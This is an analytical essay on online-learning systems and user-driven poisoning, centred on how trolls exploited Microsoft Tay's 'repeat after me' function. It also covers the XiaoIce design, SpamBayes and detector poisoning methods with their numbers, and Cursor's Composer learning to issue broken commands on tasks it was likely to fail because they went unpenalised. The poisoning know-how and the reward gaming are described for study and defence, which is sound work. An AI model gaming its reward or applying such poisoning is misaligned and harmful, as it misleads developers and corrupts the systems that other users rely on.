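# Microsoft Tay and hostile user feedback against systems that learn online

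## What does it mean for a system to learn online from its users?

Online learning is machine learning in which a system keeps changing after its release, in response to what people do with it. Developers more usually train a model on a fixed body of data, test it, release it and leave it unchanged until the next version. Large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, are mostly developed this way. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 683 papers, notes that a deployed model's parameters, or weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine the model's output), do not change automatically with new conversations.

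An online learner is a deployed system whose later behaviour depends on what its users did earlier, whether through continuous updates or frequent retraining. This is useful when users are sincere, but insincere users can make the system behave badly. The standard example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft withdrew within a day of its launch in March 2016. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse et al., 2022), a survey of attacks on training data, lists Tay among the cases where such attacks have happened in practice.

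### The learning loop

Four things describe an online learner: a state, an input from a user, an update rule, and the new state that results. The state is whatever the system keeps from one moment to the next and draws on when it produces output, for instance a model's parameters, a table of votes or a file of notes. The update rule is the procedure that turns new user input into a change in the system. Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2019), in *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, write one turn of the loop as

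θₜ₊₁ = f(θₜ, zₜ)

where θₜ is the state at time t, zₜ is the item that has just arrived and f is the update rule. Since each new state is the starting point for the next update, the state at any moment depends on the launch version and on everything that has come in since. That ordered stream of messages, clicks, ratings or votes is the system's experience sequence.

For f, Zhang and colleagues give the example of gradient descent, the ordinary way of training a neural network:

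θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η∇ℓ(θₜ, zₜ)

The new parameters equal the old parameters minus a step size (η) times the gradient of the loss on the latest input. The loss ℓ is a number that measures how badly the model fits that input. Its gradient points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so a step the other way improves the fit. For example, if a learner has one parameter θ and its loss on an input z is ½(θ − z)², the gradient is θ − z, and each update moves θ a fraction η of the way towards z. The formula doesn't depend on whether z is true or sincere, so a hostile input that reaches the update has the same kind of effect as an honest one.

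Cursor, a code editor, has a feature called Tab that proposes the programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept or ignore. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) describes how Cursor trains Tab on these choices. In a simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns a reward of 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25, so a model trained to maximise this reward will make a suggestion only when p exceeds 0.25. Each update makes rewarded outputs more likely and penalised outputs less likely. Tab handled over 400 million requests a day, and Cursor needed one and a half to two hours to roll out a new version and collect the data for the next step. Programmers who rejected good suggestions on purpose would, in principle, teach Tab to make fewer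 of them to everybody.

Jain calls the approach unusual, and most developers whose systems learn from use update them more slowly. Cursor's larger coding model, Composer, learns in batches. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a March 2026 post by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle of about five hours that gathers billions of tokens (word fragments) from user interactions, converts them into rewards, adjusts all the weights, tests the result and releases it. A company that retrains a chatbot every month on its recent conversations follows the same process less often. The update rule usually also includes a selection stage. Chen and colleagues distinguish between proposing candidate changes, choosing one or none of them, and committing the chosen change. A developer can keep bad input out at the choosing stage.

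### Four ways in which user input can change output

When a chatbot says something vile after a user has tried to make it do so, the output alone does not show whether the system has learned anything. Four mechanisms could be responsible, and they affect other users very differently.

| Mechanism | Who meets the change | How long it lasts | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct echo, with no learning | Readers of that one output | One reply | Delete the output and disable the echo |
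| Temporary context | The participants in one conversation | Until the conversation ends or the text drops out of it | Start a new conversation |
| Stored memory or counts | One user if the store is private, everyone if it is shared | Until the entry is deleted, expires or is outweighed | Remove the entry and anything derived from it |
| Changed parameters | Everyone whom the new version serves | Until later training overwrites it | Restore an earlier version, or retrain without the input |

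When a program repeats a user's words on command, it produces an echo, and its state does not change. If the program posts its replies in public, many people may read the echo and its owner may be considerably embarrassed, but the next user still gets the same system.

Temporary context is a subtler case, because a language model's output depends on both its parameters and the text it has been given so far. A user who spends an hour coaxing a model into a hostile persona has changed the text but not the parameters. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) compares the two routes. In one arm, the original model gets a fact in its prompt together with a question. In the other, the researchers train the model on twenty facts, one after another, and then ask the question with no fact in the prompt, so any effect must come from the parameters. Deleting a sentence undoes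 the effect of the prompt, but there is no such simple way to remove a fact that training has spread across the parameters.

Stored memory and counts lie between the two. A recommender that ranks songs by plays stores counts, and each play changes what other listeners see. Language models can now learn in a similar way. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) kept a model's weights frozen and connected it to a shared memory, into which the system wrote a short rule after each completed task. On 97 simulated banking tasks, feedback that only marked success or failure raised the success rate to 1.6 times that of the same model without the memory, and corrections raised it to 2.6 times. The authors work for the company that makes the memory system, so the size of the gain deserves some caution. The design matters more here, because whatever one agent writes becomes available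 to every agent connected to the store, across sessions, users and even models. A system with frozen weights can therefore still change, and a developer's assurance that it does not train on conversations does not rule out one user's input reaching another.

A private note is often easy to delete from a system's memory. Deletion can be harder in the system that Tablan and colleagues describe, because the software merges contributions that restate existing knowledge into the older entry and derives new entries by generalising over clusters of related ones. Removing the original contribution would not necessarily remove its influence from the entries that drew on it. Chen and colleagues make the more general point that one successful path is enough to prove an attack, while a claim of recovery has to cover the places where the influence might become active again. They found little evidence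 on that kind of recovery.

Changes to a model's parameters reach the furthest, and how long they last depends on the training that follows. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) reports that a model retained 19.3% of what it had learned on a first task after five later updates, and 84.8% when the training mixed earlier material with the new. A lesson planted by hostile users might therefore fade on its own, but a developer who mixes in old data to preserve useful lessons would presumably preserve the planted ones too.

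Parameter updates also affect abilities unrelated to the lesson. Over the six tasks in *In-Cell Learning*, the model lost 13.7 points on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense completion, and 8.2 of those points were already gone by the end of the first task. Wu (2026), in *Representation Drift in Continual Learning*, measured how far a sequence of seven tasks shifted a model's internal representations of general mathematics and code. The shift was 97% for mathematics and 39% for code when the updates went into one continually trained set of added weights, and 26% and 15% when they went only into a separate memory table. However, the table absorbed new tasks less well, and the tasks stored in it interfered with one another. A separate store does make updates easier to reverse. *Delta N-gram* (2026) leaves the original table untouched and writes every change into a patch that the model adds to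 it. Discarding the patch should restore the original, but it would also remove every good lesson learned in the meantime.

The mechanisms can also overlap. Chen and colleagues give the example of an instruction to choose the fastest option for this user even if it costs more. On a web page, this is someone's claim. Saved as a preference, it shapes the service one person gets, and as a workflow rule it can affect many later tasks. According to Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It*, Google researchers have published a method, still research rather than a product, that would transfer what a model learned in use into its long-term weights during scheduled offline periods.

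### A one-off trick and a poisoned learner

Security researchers have long classified attacks by when they occur. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, places poisoning at the training stage, where the attacker controls some of the data, and evasion at the deployment stage, where the attacker crafts an input that a finished model gets wrong. For generative models, it also separates poisoning from direct prompting attacks, in which a user words a request to get around the model's restrictions.

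An attacker who uses a one-off trick gets a bad answer but leaves the system unchanged. In data poisoning, the attacker supplies training input chosen to make the system learn the behavior the attacker wants. This harms other people, who may use the system long after the attacker has gone. Data poisoning through ordinary votes, ratings or thumbs up and down is called feedback poisoning.

In an online learner the two stages overlap, and one message can belong to both. It is a trick when the system answers it, and it becomes poison if the system later trains on the exchange. One workable way to tell the difference is to ask the system the same question from a fresh account before and after the attack, with nothing else changed. If the answers show a lasting difference beyond the model's normal randomness, the system's state has changed. Finding no difference is weaker evidence because, as Chen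 and colleagues point out, a stored item can go unused until a later question retrieves it.

### Three limits on the attacker

The harm poisoning can do to an online learner depends largely on how much of the input the attacker controls and what kind of control they have. The hostile share is the fraction of the learner's input that comes from attackers. Cinà and colleagues sort known attacks by the fraction of the training set they need, and count anything up to 10% as small. A single party can raise its share with fake accounts, which look like independent users. The share can also be much higher in one part of the stream than in the whole. A few dozen accounts would contribute a tiny fraction of Tab's 400 million daily requests, yet they might supply most of the feedback on some rarely used programming language. Zhang and colleagues let their attacker alter every item on its way to the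 learner, with a penalty that grows with the size of the change, whereas an ordinary user can only add their own items.

Attackers are also limited by what they know about the system. NIST distinguishes white-box attacks, in which the attacker has full knowledge of the model and its training data, from black-box attacks, in which the attacker has little or no such knowledge and uses the interfaces open to any user. A range of grey-box attacks falls in between. White-box results are mainly useful for showing the worst case. In Zhang and colleagues' paper, the attacker knows the update rule, the initial model and all past data, but not future data. One of the paper's two attack methods also works without knowledge of the update rule.

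The last limit on attackers is whether they can see the effect of earlier input and adapt to it. Someone who corrupts a fixed dataset has one chance, whereas someone attacking an online learner can submit something, see what changed and choose the next input accordingly. Zhang and colleagues give this as a reason why online poisoning may be the more severe threat. Their attacker plans several steps ahead, carries out only the first, and then plans again from the new state. Less planning may be enough. *Attacks on Online Learners* (Margiotta, Goldt and Sanguinetti, 2023) compared an attacker who looked only one update ahead with a hypothetical one who knew all the future data, and found that the first could do as well if the attack was well calibrated. However, that attacker could read the learner's parameters directly. A chatbot's users see only its replies, and if it is retrained monthly,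 they must wait weeks to see what effect they had.

### Why a test at launch is not enough

Testing a fixed model before release examines the same model that the public will use. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of continual learning, describes the opposing argument that developers can test a fixed system exhaustively and catalogue its failures before anyone depends on it. "Exhaustively" overstates what testing can do, given how many inputs a modern model accepts. The paper replies that the world changes around a fixed system, which then either degrades or needs people to intervene, and that both carry risks. That may well be a good reason to build systems that learn online, but it doesn't make a test before release informative about them.

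In the notation above, a launch test examines θ₀, while the users who arrive at time t interact with θₜ. A behaviour is reachable if the system does not show it at launch but can acquire it through some experience sequence. The launch version may pass every test while a great deal of bad behaviour is reachable from it. Testers cannot try every sequence, because k possible inputs at each step give kᵀ different sequences of length T, and k is enormous for a system that accepts free text. Someone with complete control of the input could probably teach a flexible model almost anything, so the reachable behaviours that matter most are those an attacker could bring about with a realistic share of the input, realistic knowledge and a realistic view of the results.

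A system can acquire behaviour that its launch test did not reveal even when nobody attacks it. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) tested language-model agents before and after they built up memories of past tasks. In one comparison, none of the models behaved unsafely without memory, but unsafe behaviour appeared once memory had accumulated. In a customer-service scenario, particular incidents in the agent's experience could set off the change abruptly, so a run of good results gave little warning. Behaviour also changed in a live product, Cursor's Composer, whose users were programmers trying to get their work done. Cursor's training process at first discarded examples in which the model issued an invalid command. Jackson and colleagues report that Composer learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because these commands were never penalised.

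It helps to test each new version before release, as Cursor does, but this takes substantial resources and can miss problems. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), which covers models that control robots, warns that any update can erode safe behaviour unnoticed until something fails, and judges a complete re-test impractical. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) uses the term "assurance renewal" for deciding whether an earlier safety claim can carry over to a changed system. Tablan and colleagues say their shared memory avoids the need for a fresh safety evaluation after every weight update, but the results on accumulated memory suggest that such a system needs re-testing too.

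Even a perfect test of a system that learns online shows only how the current version behaves. To find out how it could behave after learning more, testers also have to simulate the users it would learn from. Jackson and colleagues consider this the hardest part of building a realistic training environment, since the computer on which Composer runs its commands is much easier to simulate than the person giving it instructions.

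## What happened to Tay, and did it learn its abuse or only repeat it?

Tay was a chatbot for young Americans that Microsoft released on Twitter and the messaging services Kik and GroupMe on 23 March 2016. Within hours it was posting racist and sexist abuse, and Microsoft withdrew it after about 16 hours. The public evidence suggests that much of the worst output came from users who had found a function that made Tay repeat whatever they typed. The usual explanation, that Twitter users taught Tay to be racist, goes further than this evidence. It remains unclear whether Tay also took in anything from hostile users and later used it on other people.

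### From launch to withdrawal

Microsoft said on Tay's website, which Snopes quotes, that its Technology and Research and Bing teams built the bot for research on "conversational understanding" and aimed it at 18- to 24-year-olds in the United States. Tay's main source was public data, which Microsoft said it had anonymised. Staff, including improvisational comedians, supplied further material. According to The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft’s AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016), the company also claimed to have "modeled, cleaned, and filtered" the data. Tay could therefore draw on a large body of other people's text before any user wrote to it.

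Microsoft also promised that Tay would learn, but the promise was vague. On the website, Microsoft told users that the more they chatted with Tay, the smarter it would get, "so the experience can be more personalized for you". Fortune (2016) reported on launch day that Tay would record conversations to tailor its speech to particular people. One of the developers made a similar remark to the press, and the version in Walker (2016) also concerns how Tay "can speak to you". These statements are all compatible with a separate memory for each user. None describes a shared store or shared parameters, which users would have had to change to corrupt Tay for everybody.

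Tay sent its first tweet at 12:14 UTC, or 8:14 a.m. in New York. TechCabal's *Microsoft created an AI bot* (2016), from Nigeria, gives the time as 1:14 p.m., the same moment in Lagos, and the time stamp encoded in the tweet's ID number confirms it. Just past midnight, apparently New York time, Tay signed off with a tweet about needing sleep. New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* reports that Tay sent more than 96,000 tweets in 16 hours. That is about 100 a minute, far too many for a small staff to read before they went out.

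The best record of the hours in between comes from Russell Thomas, then a doctoral student in computational social science, on his blog Exploring Possibility Space (2016). A thread about Tay opened at 11:00 on /pol/, a board on the anonymous forum 4chan whose users enjoy baiting the mainstream. For hours they tried abuse on Tay more or less at random. At about 16:50 a Twitter user stumbled on the command "repeat after me", which made Tay repeat whatever text followed. Five minutes later somebody posted instructions on /pol/, with an example showing that they worked. Thomas gives no time zone, so the trick was public for about seven hours before Tay signed off if these are New York times, or about four if they are Californian. According to BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi*, word also spread on 8chan, a similar forum.

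Microsoft began deleting the worst tweets the next morning. Its first statement, on 24 March, treated the abuse as a by-product of learning, saying "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate" (quoted in Ingram, 2016). In another statement that day, quoted in eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*, the company blamed "a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills". On 25 March Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, wrote that the company was "deeply sorry" and would bring Tay back only when it could better anticipate malicious intent. By then Microsoft was describing a coordinated attack on a vulnerability, and Lee admitted a "critical oversight". The Washington Post's *Trolls turned Tay, Microsoft’s fun millennial AI bot, into a genocidal maniac* (2016) pointed out that he did not specify what his team had overlooked.

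Microsoft never publicly reconciled the two descriptions, which imply different faults. If Tay learned abuse from its users, the update rule is at fault. But a vulnerability could be any function that lets a user control the output, including one that leaves the system's state unchanged.

Microsoft accidentally put Tay back online on 30 March during testing. Tay posted a boast, which Prospect also records, about smoking drugs in front of police officers. It then sent followers the same message several times a second, telling them they were too fast and should take a rest. Microsoft took Tay down again and restricted access to the account. It never re-released Tay, and in December 2016 it launched a successor, Zo.

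### The evidence for copying

The Verge searched Tay's tweets and concluded that many of the nastiest were copies of what users had told it to repeat. BuzzFeed News describes a user who tried to goad Tay into an anti-Semitic remark. Tay declined to comment on such issues, but the user then succeeded by switching to the "repeat after me" game. Tay did not need to learn anything between the refusal and the abuse. Whatever filter governed its ordinary replies evidently did not stop text repeated through the game.

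BuzzFeed News nevertheless claims that Tay learned the abuse and began to produce it unprompted. Its article offers little support for that claim, since in many of the examples it calls the most glaring, a user asked Tay to repeat something and Tay did.

Davi Ottenheimer, a security writer, argues the opposite in flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me* (2016). In his view, somebody had left a back door open and users dictated the abuse to Tay, so learning had nothing to do with it. He writes that he analysed tens of thousands of tweets and that the cause was "almost always dictation". If this count is right, it nearly settles where most of the abuse came from. But he published only a small sample, which he calls non-random, so no reader can check the proportion. At one point he also makes the stronger claim that any objectionable statement began with someone typing "repeat after me", which the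 next group of tweets shows is false.

Thomas's change of mind is better evidence. He first argued that the dictated phrases entered Tay's language system and came back in later conversations, which would have made the echo a form of data poisoning. He then searched for examples, found none, and withdrew the claim. Because he was looking for support for his own theory, his failure to find any is some evidence against it. That evidence is limited, because Microsoft was deleting tweets and at least one of his other examples came from a cached copy of a page.

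Both writers warn that screenshots of Tay's tweets can mislead. A user could dictate a slogan to Tay, crop out the request and post only the reply, which then looked like a spontaneous opinion. Thomas noticed that the pictures in one news article seemed to come from the trolls' own posts rather than from the Twitter threads. Using such pictures to count Tay's unprompted tweets would produce too high a number.

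It is less clear how the function got into Tay. In Exploring Possibility Space's *Microsoft #TAYFAIL Smoking Gun* (2016), Thomas inferred that it was left over from ALICE, an older chatbot whose rules are open to anyone, or from a similar rule library. Ottenheimer calls this scientific proof, but the match is loose. When Thomas typed "repeat after me" into a public version of ALICE, it returned three dots, and it echoed him only when he used a different command, "repeat this". BuzzFeed News describes the function as one of Tay's games, alongside another that drew a circle around a face in a photograph and added a caption. This suggests that the designers included it deliberately but had not considered what people would do with it. Under either account, the function repeated users' words directly and involved no learning.

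Abuse that a chatbot only repeats can still hurt people. Zoe Quinn, a frequent target of the Gamergate online harassment campaign, posted a screenshot of Tay insulting her after another user had prompted it.

### Replies that nobody dictated

The Verge reports several statements by Tay that rule out the simplest version of the copying theory, in which Tay only repeated what users told it to repeat. In the middle of an unremarkable conversation, a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist. Tay replied, "ricky gervais learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism", though nobody had asked it to repeat that sentence. Within 15 hours, Tay also called feminism a "cult" and a "cancer" and posted "i love feminism now". It produced both praise and a transphobic insult about Caitlyn Jenner, a transgender celebrity, neither of them on request.

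Tay's unrequested replies do not establish that it learned from hostile users. Such a reply could draw on text stored after launch, on parameters that users had shifted, or on material in the system from the start. The caption game could produce offensive output in another way. Tay put the words "swag alert" on a picture of a Nazi leader, which would have required only a stock of cheerful captions and no check on whose face was in the picture.

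Thomas reads the Gervais answer as typical of a program that assembles sentences from a large corpus. The answer links Hitler, totalitarianism and atheism, and attaches them to the wrong person. He suggests that asking whether Gervais was a Christian might have produced an equally odd sentence about Jesus as the inventor of Christianity. Public internet text contains plenty of arguments about Hitler and atheism, so this explanation does not depend on hostile users. But hostile users were sending Tay Nazi material at around the same time, and the sentence could have come from one of them. The tweet is dated 23 March, which is not enough to tell whether the relevant messages came before or after it.

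Tay's contradictory replies about feminism are weak evidence that it was choosing among sentences by many different people. If hostile users had shifted its parameters strongly against feminism, its answers would probably have moved in that direction and mostly stayed there. *From Eliza to XiaoIce* (Shum, He and Li, 2018), a paper by Microsoft researchers, lists inconsistent personality and responses in long dialogues as the key technical limitation of XiaoIce, Tay's Chinese predecessor. Contradictions can therefore arise without an attack, and they do not show whether the sentences were in Tay's data at launch or arrived during the day.

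Microsoft's staff may also have changed Tay while it was running. After some users persistently tried to teach it that supporting Gamergate was good, it answered one of them with "i think i do". It also gave other people near-identical replies condemning Gamergate and declaring all genders equal. The Washington Post took these as a sign that staff had intervened, while Thomas thought they came from a rule against trolling. The Post's explanation would mean that the replies changed during the day, whereas a rule could have been there since launch and failed to cover one form of the question. Either way, some of Tay's behaviour came from prepared text, including its careful answers about Eric Garner, a Black man who died after a New York police officer put him in a chokehold.

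Several accounts say that Tay reused or absorbed what users told it. MIT Technology Review's *How to Fix Microsoft’s Offensive Chatbot Using Tips from Marvin Minsky* (2016) describes a system designed to use text from its interactions in its responses, but objects to calling this "learning". A later account in the AI Incident Database claims that Tay internalised the trolls' language and repeated it unprompted, and gives the Gervais reply as its example. Much of the public case for learning relies on that reply and a few others like it.

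Most of the academic literature assumes that Tay learned its abuse from users. Neff and Nagy (2016), in *Talking to Bots*, take this as given, though the mechanism matters less to their subject, which is how people attribute agency to a bot. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (2020), a paper on systems that serve several people with conflicting aims, states that pranksters trained Tay to mix racist comments into its conversation. *Chatbot Deployment Considerations for Application-Agnostic Human-Machine Dialogues* (2025) goes further and describes the model as training on hostile tweets. Its examples of offensive replies include the one about drugs and the police, which Tay posted during its accidental return a week later. These works may be right, but they add no evidence about Tay's update rule.

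### What the design of XiaoIce suggests

The closest thing to a published design for Tay is that of XiaoIce, a chatbot Microsoft launched in China in May 2014. Lee wrote that the company had hoped Tay would repeat XiaoIce's success. According to *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2018), early versions worked mainly by retrieval, searching a database for something a person had already written and using it as the reply. The paper's timeline lists retrieval as the basis of general conversation from 2014. Neural generation, in which a network composes new sentences, appears only with the version of August 2017.

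Each entry in the database pairs a message with a response. The developers first collected pairs from social networks, forums and news comments. After the launch they added XiaoIce's own conversations with users, which came to more than 30 billion pairs by May 2018. Software labels each pair with features such as topic, sentiment and the speaker's apparent personality. It then discards pairs that do not fit XiaoIce's character or contain inappropriate content or personal information. When a user writes something, the program retrieves up to 400 candidate responses from this database. A second program scores the candidates for relevance and for fit with the conversation and the character, and the system picks at random among those above a threshold. If no valid response remains, or if the user's message contains improper content, the system uses a line written by an editor.

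The state of such a system is a database D, and the update rule can be written as

Dₜ₊₁ = Dₜ ∪ F(cₜ)

where cₜ is the latest conversation and F(cₜ) is the set of pairs from it that survive the filter. Zhou and colleagues report that 70% of XiaoIce's responses came from its own past conversations. If the stored pairs include what a user wrote in answer to XiaoIce, then that user's words can later reach a stranger as XiaoIce's reply. Everything then depends on F.

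The design may also explain why Tay contradicted itself. Because the final choice is random, the same question can get opposite answers from an unchanged database. A question about feminism could get either a hostile or a friendly reply if sentences of both kinds scored above the threshold.

The echo function also fits XiaoIce's design. XiaoIce has some 230 "skills", separate modules for games and tasks, many of which start when the user types a particular command. Most use hand-written rules and templates. "Repeat after me" would be an ordinary skill of this kind, and Microsoft used the same word when it complained about abuse of Tay's "commenting skills". If Tay had such a skill and also stored its own conversations, echoing and learning would be harder to separate. Tay would echo a dictated slogan the first time, and once the slogan was in the database, Tay could use it in reply to somebody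 who had not asked for it. Thomas proposed essentially this theory, then dropped it for lack of examples.

The evidence doesn't support carrying the comparison much further. Zhou and colleagues do not discuss Tay, and the two systems could have shared an ambition without sharing code. An anonymous commenter on Thomas's blog, who claimed to have worked on Tay early on, called it a search engine. That would match the retrieval design, but nobody appears to have verified the claim. The 70% figure describes XiaoIce after years of conversations, while Tay ran for only 16 hours. Zhou and colleagues also describe XiaoIce as it was after Tay's failure, so some of the filtering may have been a response to that failure.

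Whether Tay learned its abuse depends mostly on how often it updated its database. Abuse from the afternoon could resurface in the evening only if Tay added new conversations within hours. Shum and colleagues write that a social chatbot should continuously learn and improve from its interactions with users, but they are describing a goal and give no schedule. If Tay updated its database only once a day, almost everything it posted must have come from the launch version or from direct requests, whatever Microsoft planned for later.

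I think the echo function was the main cause of the worst tweets, and Tay's original data was probably the source of some of the tweets users didn't request.

 Reuse of users' text within the day remains possible. No public evidence points specifically to changed parameters.

### The records that would settle it

Microsoft does not appear to have published Tay's update rule or a technical post-mortem. Lee's apology is still its fullest public explanation, and outsiders have had to work from surviving tweets, screenshots and comparisons with other bots.

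Microsoft's internal records could probably resolve the dispute, because they would look different under each explanation. Investigators would most need the complete, timestamped conversations, including deleted tweets and the exchanges on Kik and GroupMe. They would also need a log of whether each reply came from a game, a prepared answer, a retrieved sentence or a generator, along with dated copies of Tay's stored text and parameters and a list of the changes staff made during the day.

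| Explanation | What the records would show if it were right |
|---|---|
| Built-in echo | A request to repeat the text comes just before the abusive reply, and the log names the echo function |
| Reuse of stored user text | The reply matches or closely follows something that another user sent after launch |
| Parameters changed by users | With the same stored text, the last version gives abusive answers more often than the launch version |
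| Abusive material in the original data | The launch version gives the same kind of answer before it has received any user input |

An engineer could test whether Tay learned the Gervais reply from users by asking the launch version the same question several hundred times. If Tay's replies were partly random, a single harmless answer would prove little. If the launch version produced similar sentences about Hitler, the users of 23 March would not be to blame for that reply.

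Even modest logs can show that a bot learned its abuse from users. Thomas quotes a hobbyist whose chatbot became racist a day or two after activation. The hobbyist used the logs to trace the change to one especially vitriolic user. The bot became much less racist over the following months as it learned from other people, though it never stopped entirely. This case is better evidence of a bot learning abuse than anything public about Tay.

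### How coordinated was the attack?

Microsoft called the incident a coordinated attack by "a subset of people", and there was some coordination. The /pol/ threads gave hostile users a common target and a place to show off their results, and the post at 16:55 gave them a tested method. According to the AI Incident Database, a 4chan post also urged readers to flood Tay with racist, misogynistic and anti-Semitic language. People who follow such a post are acting together in a meaningful sense, even if they have never met.

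There is much less evidence of planning. Thomas found no sign that the early participants knew how Tay worked, and in his account one person discovered the echo function by chance. None of the press reports describes a leader, a division of tasks or a schedule, and none documents fake accounts. It is also unclear whether most participants wanted to change what Tay learned. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* describes them as pranksters looking for offensive entertainment, and a screenshot of a single echo was enough for that.

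Many others seem to have imitated what they saw. BuzzFeed News reports that once it became clear that Tay could be made to post almost anything, other people joined in, including the user who switched to the repeating game after a failed provocation. Tay's replies were public, so every successful trick also showed the method to people who had never visited 4chan. Microsoft's word "coordinated" fits the sharing of instructions on the forums, but it probably overstates how organised the rest was. The word also suited Microsoft, since a planned attack sounds harder to prevent than a crowd playing with a feature that would repeat anything.

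The hostile share of Tay's input is unknown because neither Microsoft's statements nor the press accounts give the number of people who took part or the fraction of Tay's 96,000 tweets that replied to them.

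## Was Tay's failure foreseeable, and why did testing miss it?

By March 2016, anyone who followed the news could have known that people would try to make a company's automated Twitter account publish Nazi material. Security researchers had spent ten years showing that hostile input could corrupt a system that learns. Microsoft therefore had good reason to expect an attack on Tay, even if nobody predicted the specific one that happened. The company tested Tay before the launch, but its description of the tests suggests that they mostly measured how Tay responded to people who wanted a pleasant conversation.

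### Earlier bots that went wrong

Bot or Not?, a web game Anthony Garvan made in 2014, comes closest to the popular account of Tay. Players chatted with a randomly assigned partner and guessed whether it was another player or a program. The program learned from its earlier conversations. According to a Washington Post article that NDTV republished, the game spread on Reddit, and when Garvan later typed "hi" to his own bot, it answered with a racial slur. He learned from comments about the game that some players had worked out that the bot would eventually reuse people's phrases. "A handful" of them had flooded it with racist messages. Garvan removed the slurs and changed the game to tease anyone who typed them again, which at least partly fixed the problem.

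Garvan had only greeted the bot, so it was reusing stored user text, which is one possible explanation for Tay's unrequested replies. But the case is weaker evidence of what Microsoft could have known than its date suggests, because Garvan told the story in an essay on 24 March 2016, the day after Tay's launch. Before then, Microsoft would have learned of it only if someone there had come across the players' comments.

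Coca-Cola's failure was much better known. In February 2015 the company ran a Super Bowl advertisement inviting people to reply to negative tweets with the hashtag #MakeItHappy. Software turned the text of those tweets into cheerful pictures, such as a mouse or a palm tree in sunglasses, which Coca-Cola's account published. An employee of Gawker, an American news and gossip site, noticed that it had also turned a white nationalist slogan into a balloon dog. Gawker then built a Twitter bot that posted lines from *Mein Kampf* and tagged them for conversion. The Drum's *Coca-Cola scraps #MakeItHappy Twitter promo following Gawker hijack* (2015) reports that this went on for several hours before Coca-Cola's staff noticed and ended the campaign. The Guardian's *Coca-Cola pulls Twitter campaign after it was tricked into quoting Mein Kampf* (2015) brought the story to a wide readership more than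 a year before Tay.

Coca-Cola's advertising campaign used no machine learning. Its flaw was that strangers could choose words that the company then published under its own name, and Tay's "repeat after me" function had the same flaw. If users dictated most of Tay's worst tweets, the campaign is the best precedent for them. The weakness was easier to see at Coca-Cola, though, because republishing strangers' words was the whole campaign, while in Tay it was one function among many.

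To make the language of IBM's question-answering system Watson less formal, a researcher gave it the Urban Dictionary, a website of slang definitions. Fortune's *Teaching IBM's Watson the meaning of OMG* (2013) reports that Watson could not tell polite language from profanity and swore in an answer to a researcher during tests. The team built a filter and deleted the dictionary from Watson's memory. Ordinary questions were enough to expose the fault without an attacker, so IBM found it before the public did.

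| Case | Learned from its users? | Hostile users? | Counterpart in Tay | Public before Tay's launch? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bot or Not? (2014) | Yes | Yes | Possible reuse of users' text | Only in players' comments |
| #MakeItHappy (2015) | No | Yes | The echo function | Yes, in the press |
| Watson (reported in 2013) | No, its developers supplied the text | No | Possible offensive material in the original data | Yes, in the press |

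### What researchers knew about poisoning

*Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, which Barreno, Nelson and colleagues wrote for a conference that opened on 21 March 2006, described the general problem Tay would face almost exactly ten years later. They noted that online learning gives an attacker a chance to shape how a system changes, and that a gradual attack may be hard to detect.

They worked through a simple example. A detector treats any data point within a distance R of the average of its past data as normal. It retrains on every point that it accepts, so the average moves. An attacker wants to move the accepted region until it includes something that the detector ought to flag. The best method is to submit points at the very edge of the region, in the direction of the target. If the average starts out resting on N honest points and the detector retrains after each hostile one, the i-th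 hostile point moves the average by R/(N + i). Adding up these steps shows that M hostile points can move the average by at most R·ln(1 + M/N). To move it by D times the radius, the attacker therefore needs

M ≥ N(e^D − 1)

With 1,000 honest points, a shift of one radius takes at least 1,719 hostile points, and a shift of three radii takes at least 19,086. The number required rises steeply with distance, but the attacker can eventually move the average any distance. An attacker who has to submit everything before a single round of retraining can never move the average by a full radius, however many points they send. Repeated retraining removes that limit, because each accepted point extends the region in which the next one will count as normal. The model favors the attacker by assuming that they know the detector's exact state and supply all of the new data.

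Two years later, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, a free spam filter with over 700,000 downloads. SpamBayes scores each word by how often it has appeared in spam and in legitimate mail, then combines the scores to label a message as spam, legitimate or unsure. The researchers imagined an organisation that retrains the filter regularly, perhaps weekly, on everyone's incoming mail. Their attacker could write the body of an email but had little control over its header, and the filter always learned the attacker's messages as spam.

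That label was correct, and the attack exploited it. The attacker sent emails full of ordinary words, so that after retraining the filter treated those words as signs of spam. In the most effective practical version, the emails contained the 90,000 most common words from Usenet, an old network of discussion groups. Adding about 100 such emails to a training set of 10,000 made the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate mail, enough that most users would have been better off without the filter.

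The attacker supplied only 1% of the messages, but a much larger share of the text, because each message was very long. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that when attack emails made up 2% of messages, they contained about 6.4 times as many words as the rest of the training set. That is roughly 86% of the text. A chatbot's developer could similarly underestimate hostile input by counting hostile accounts when a few of them send most of the messages.

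A second attack targeted one expected email, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. The researchers put words likely to appear in the bid into 300 attack emails. When the attacker guessed 30% of the target's words, the filter's label changed for 60% of the 20 targets. This attack also defeated one of the paper's defences, which measured how much each new message would damage the filter's performance on a sample of known mail. In a small trial, that defence caught every email containing a whole dictionary and raised no false alarms. But it could not distinguish the targeted attack's emails from normal spam, because the damage would show only on a message that had not yet arrived.

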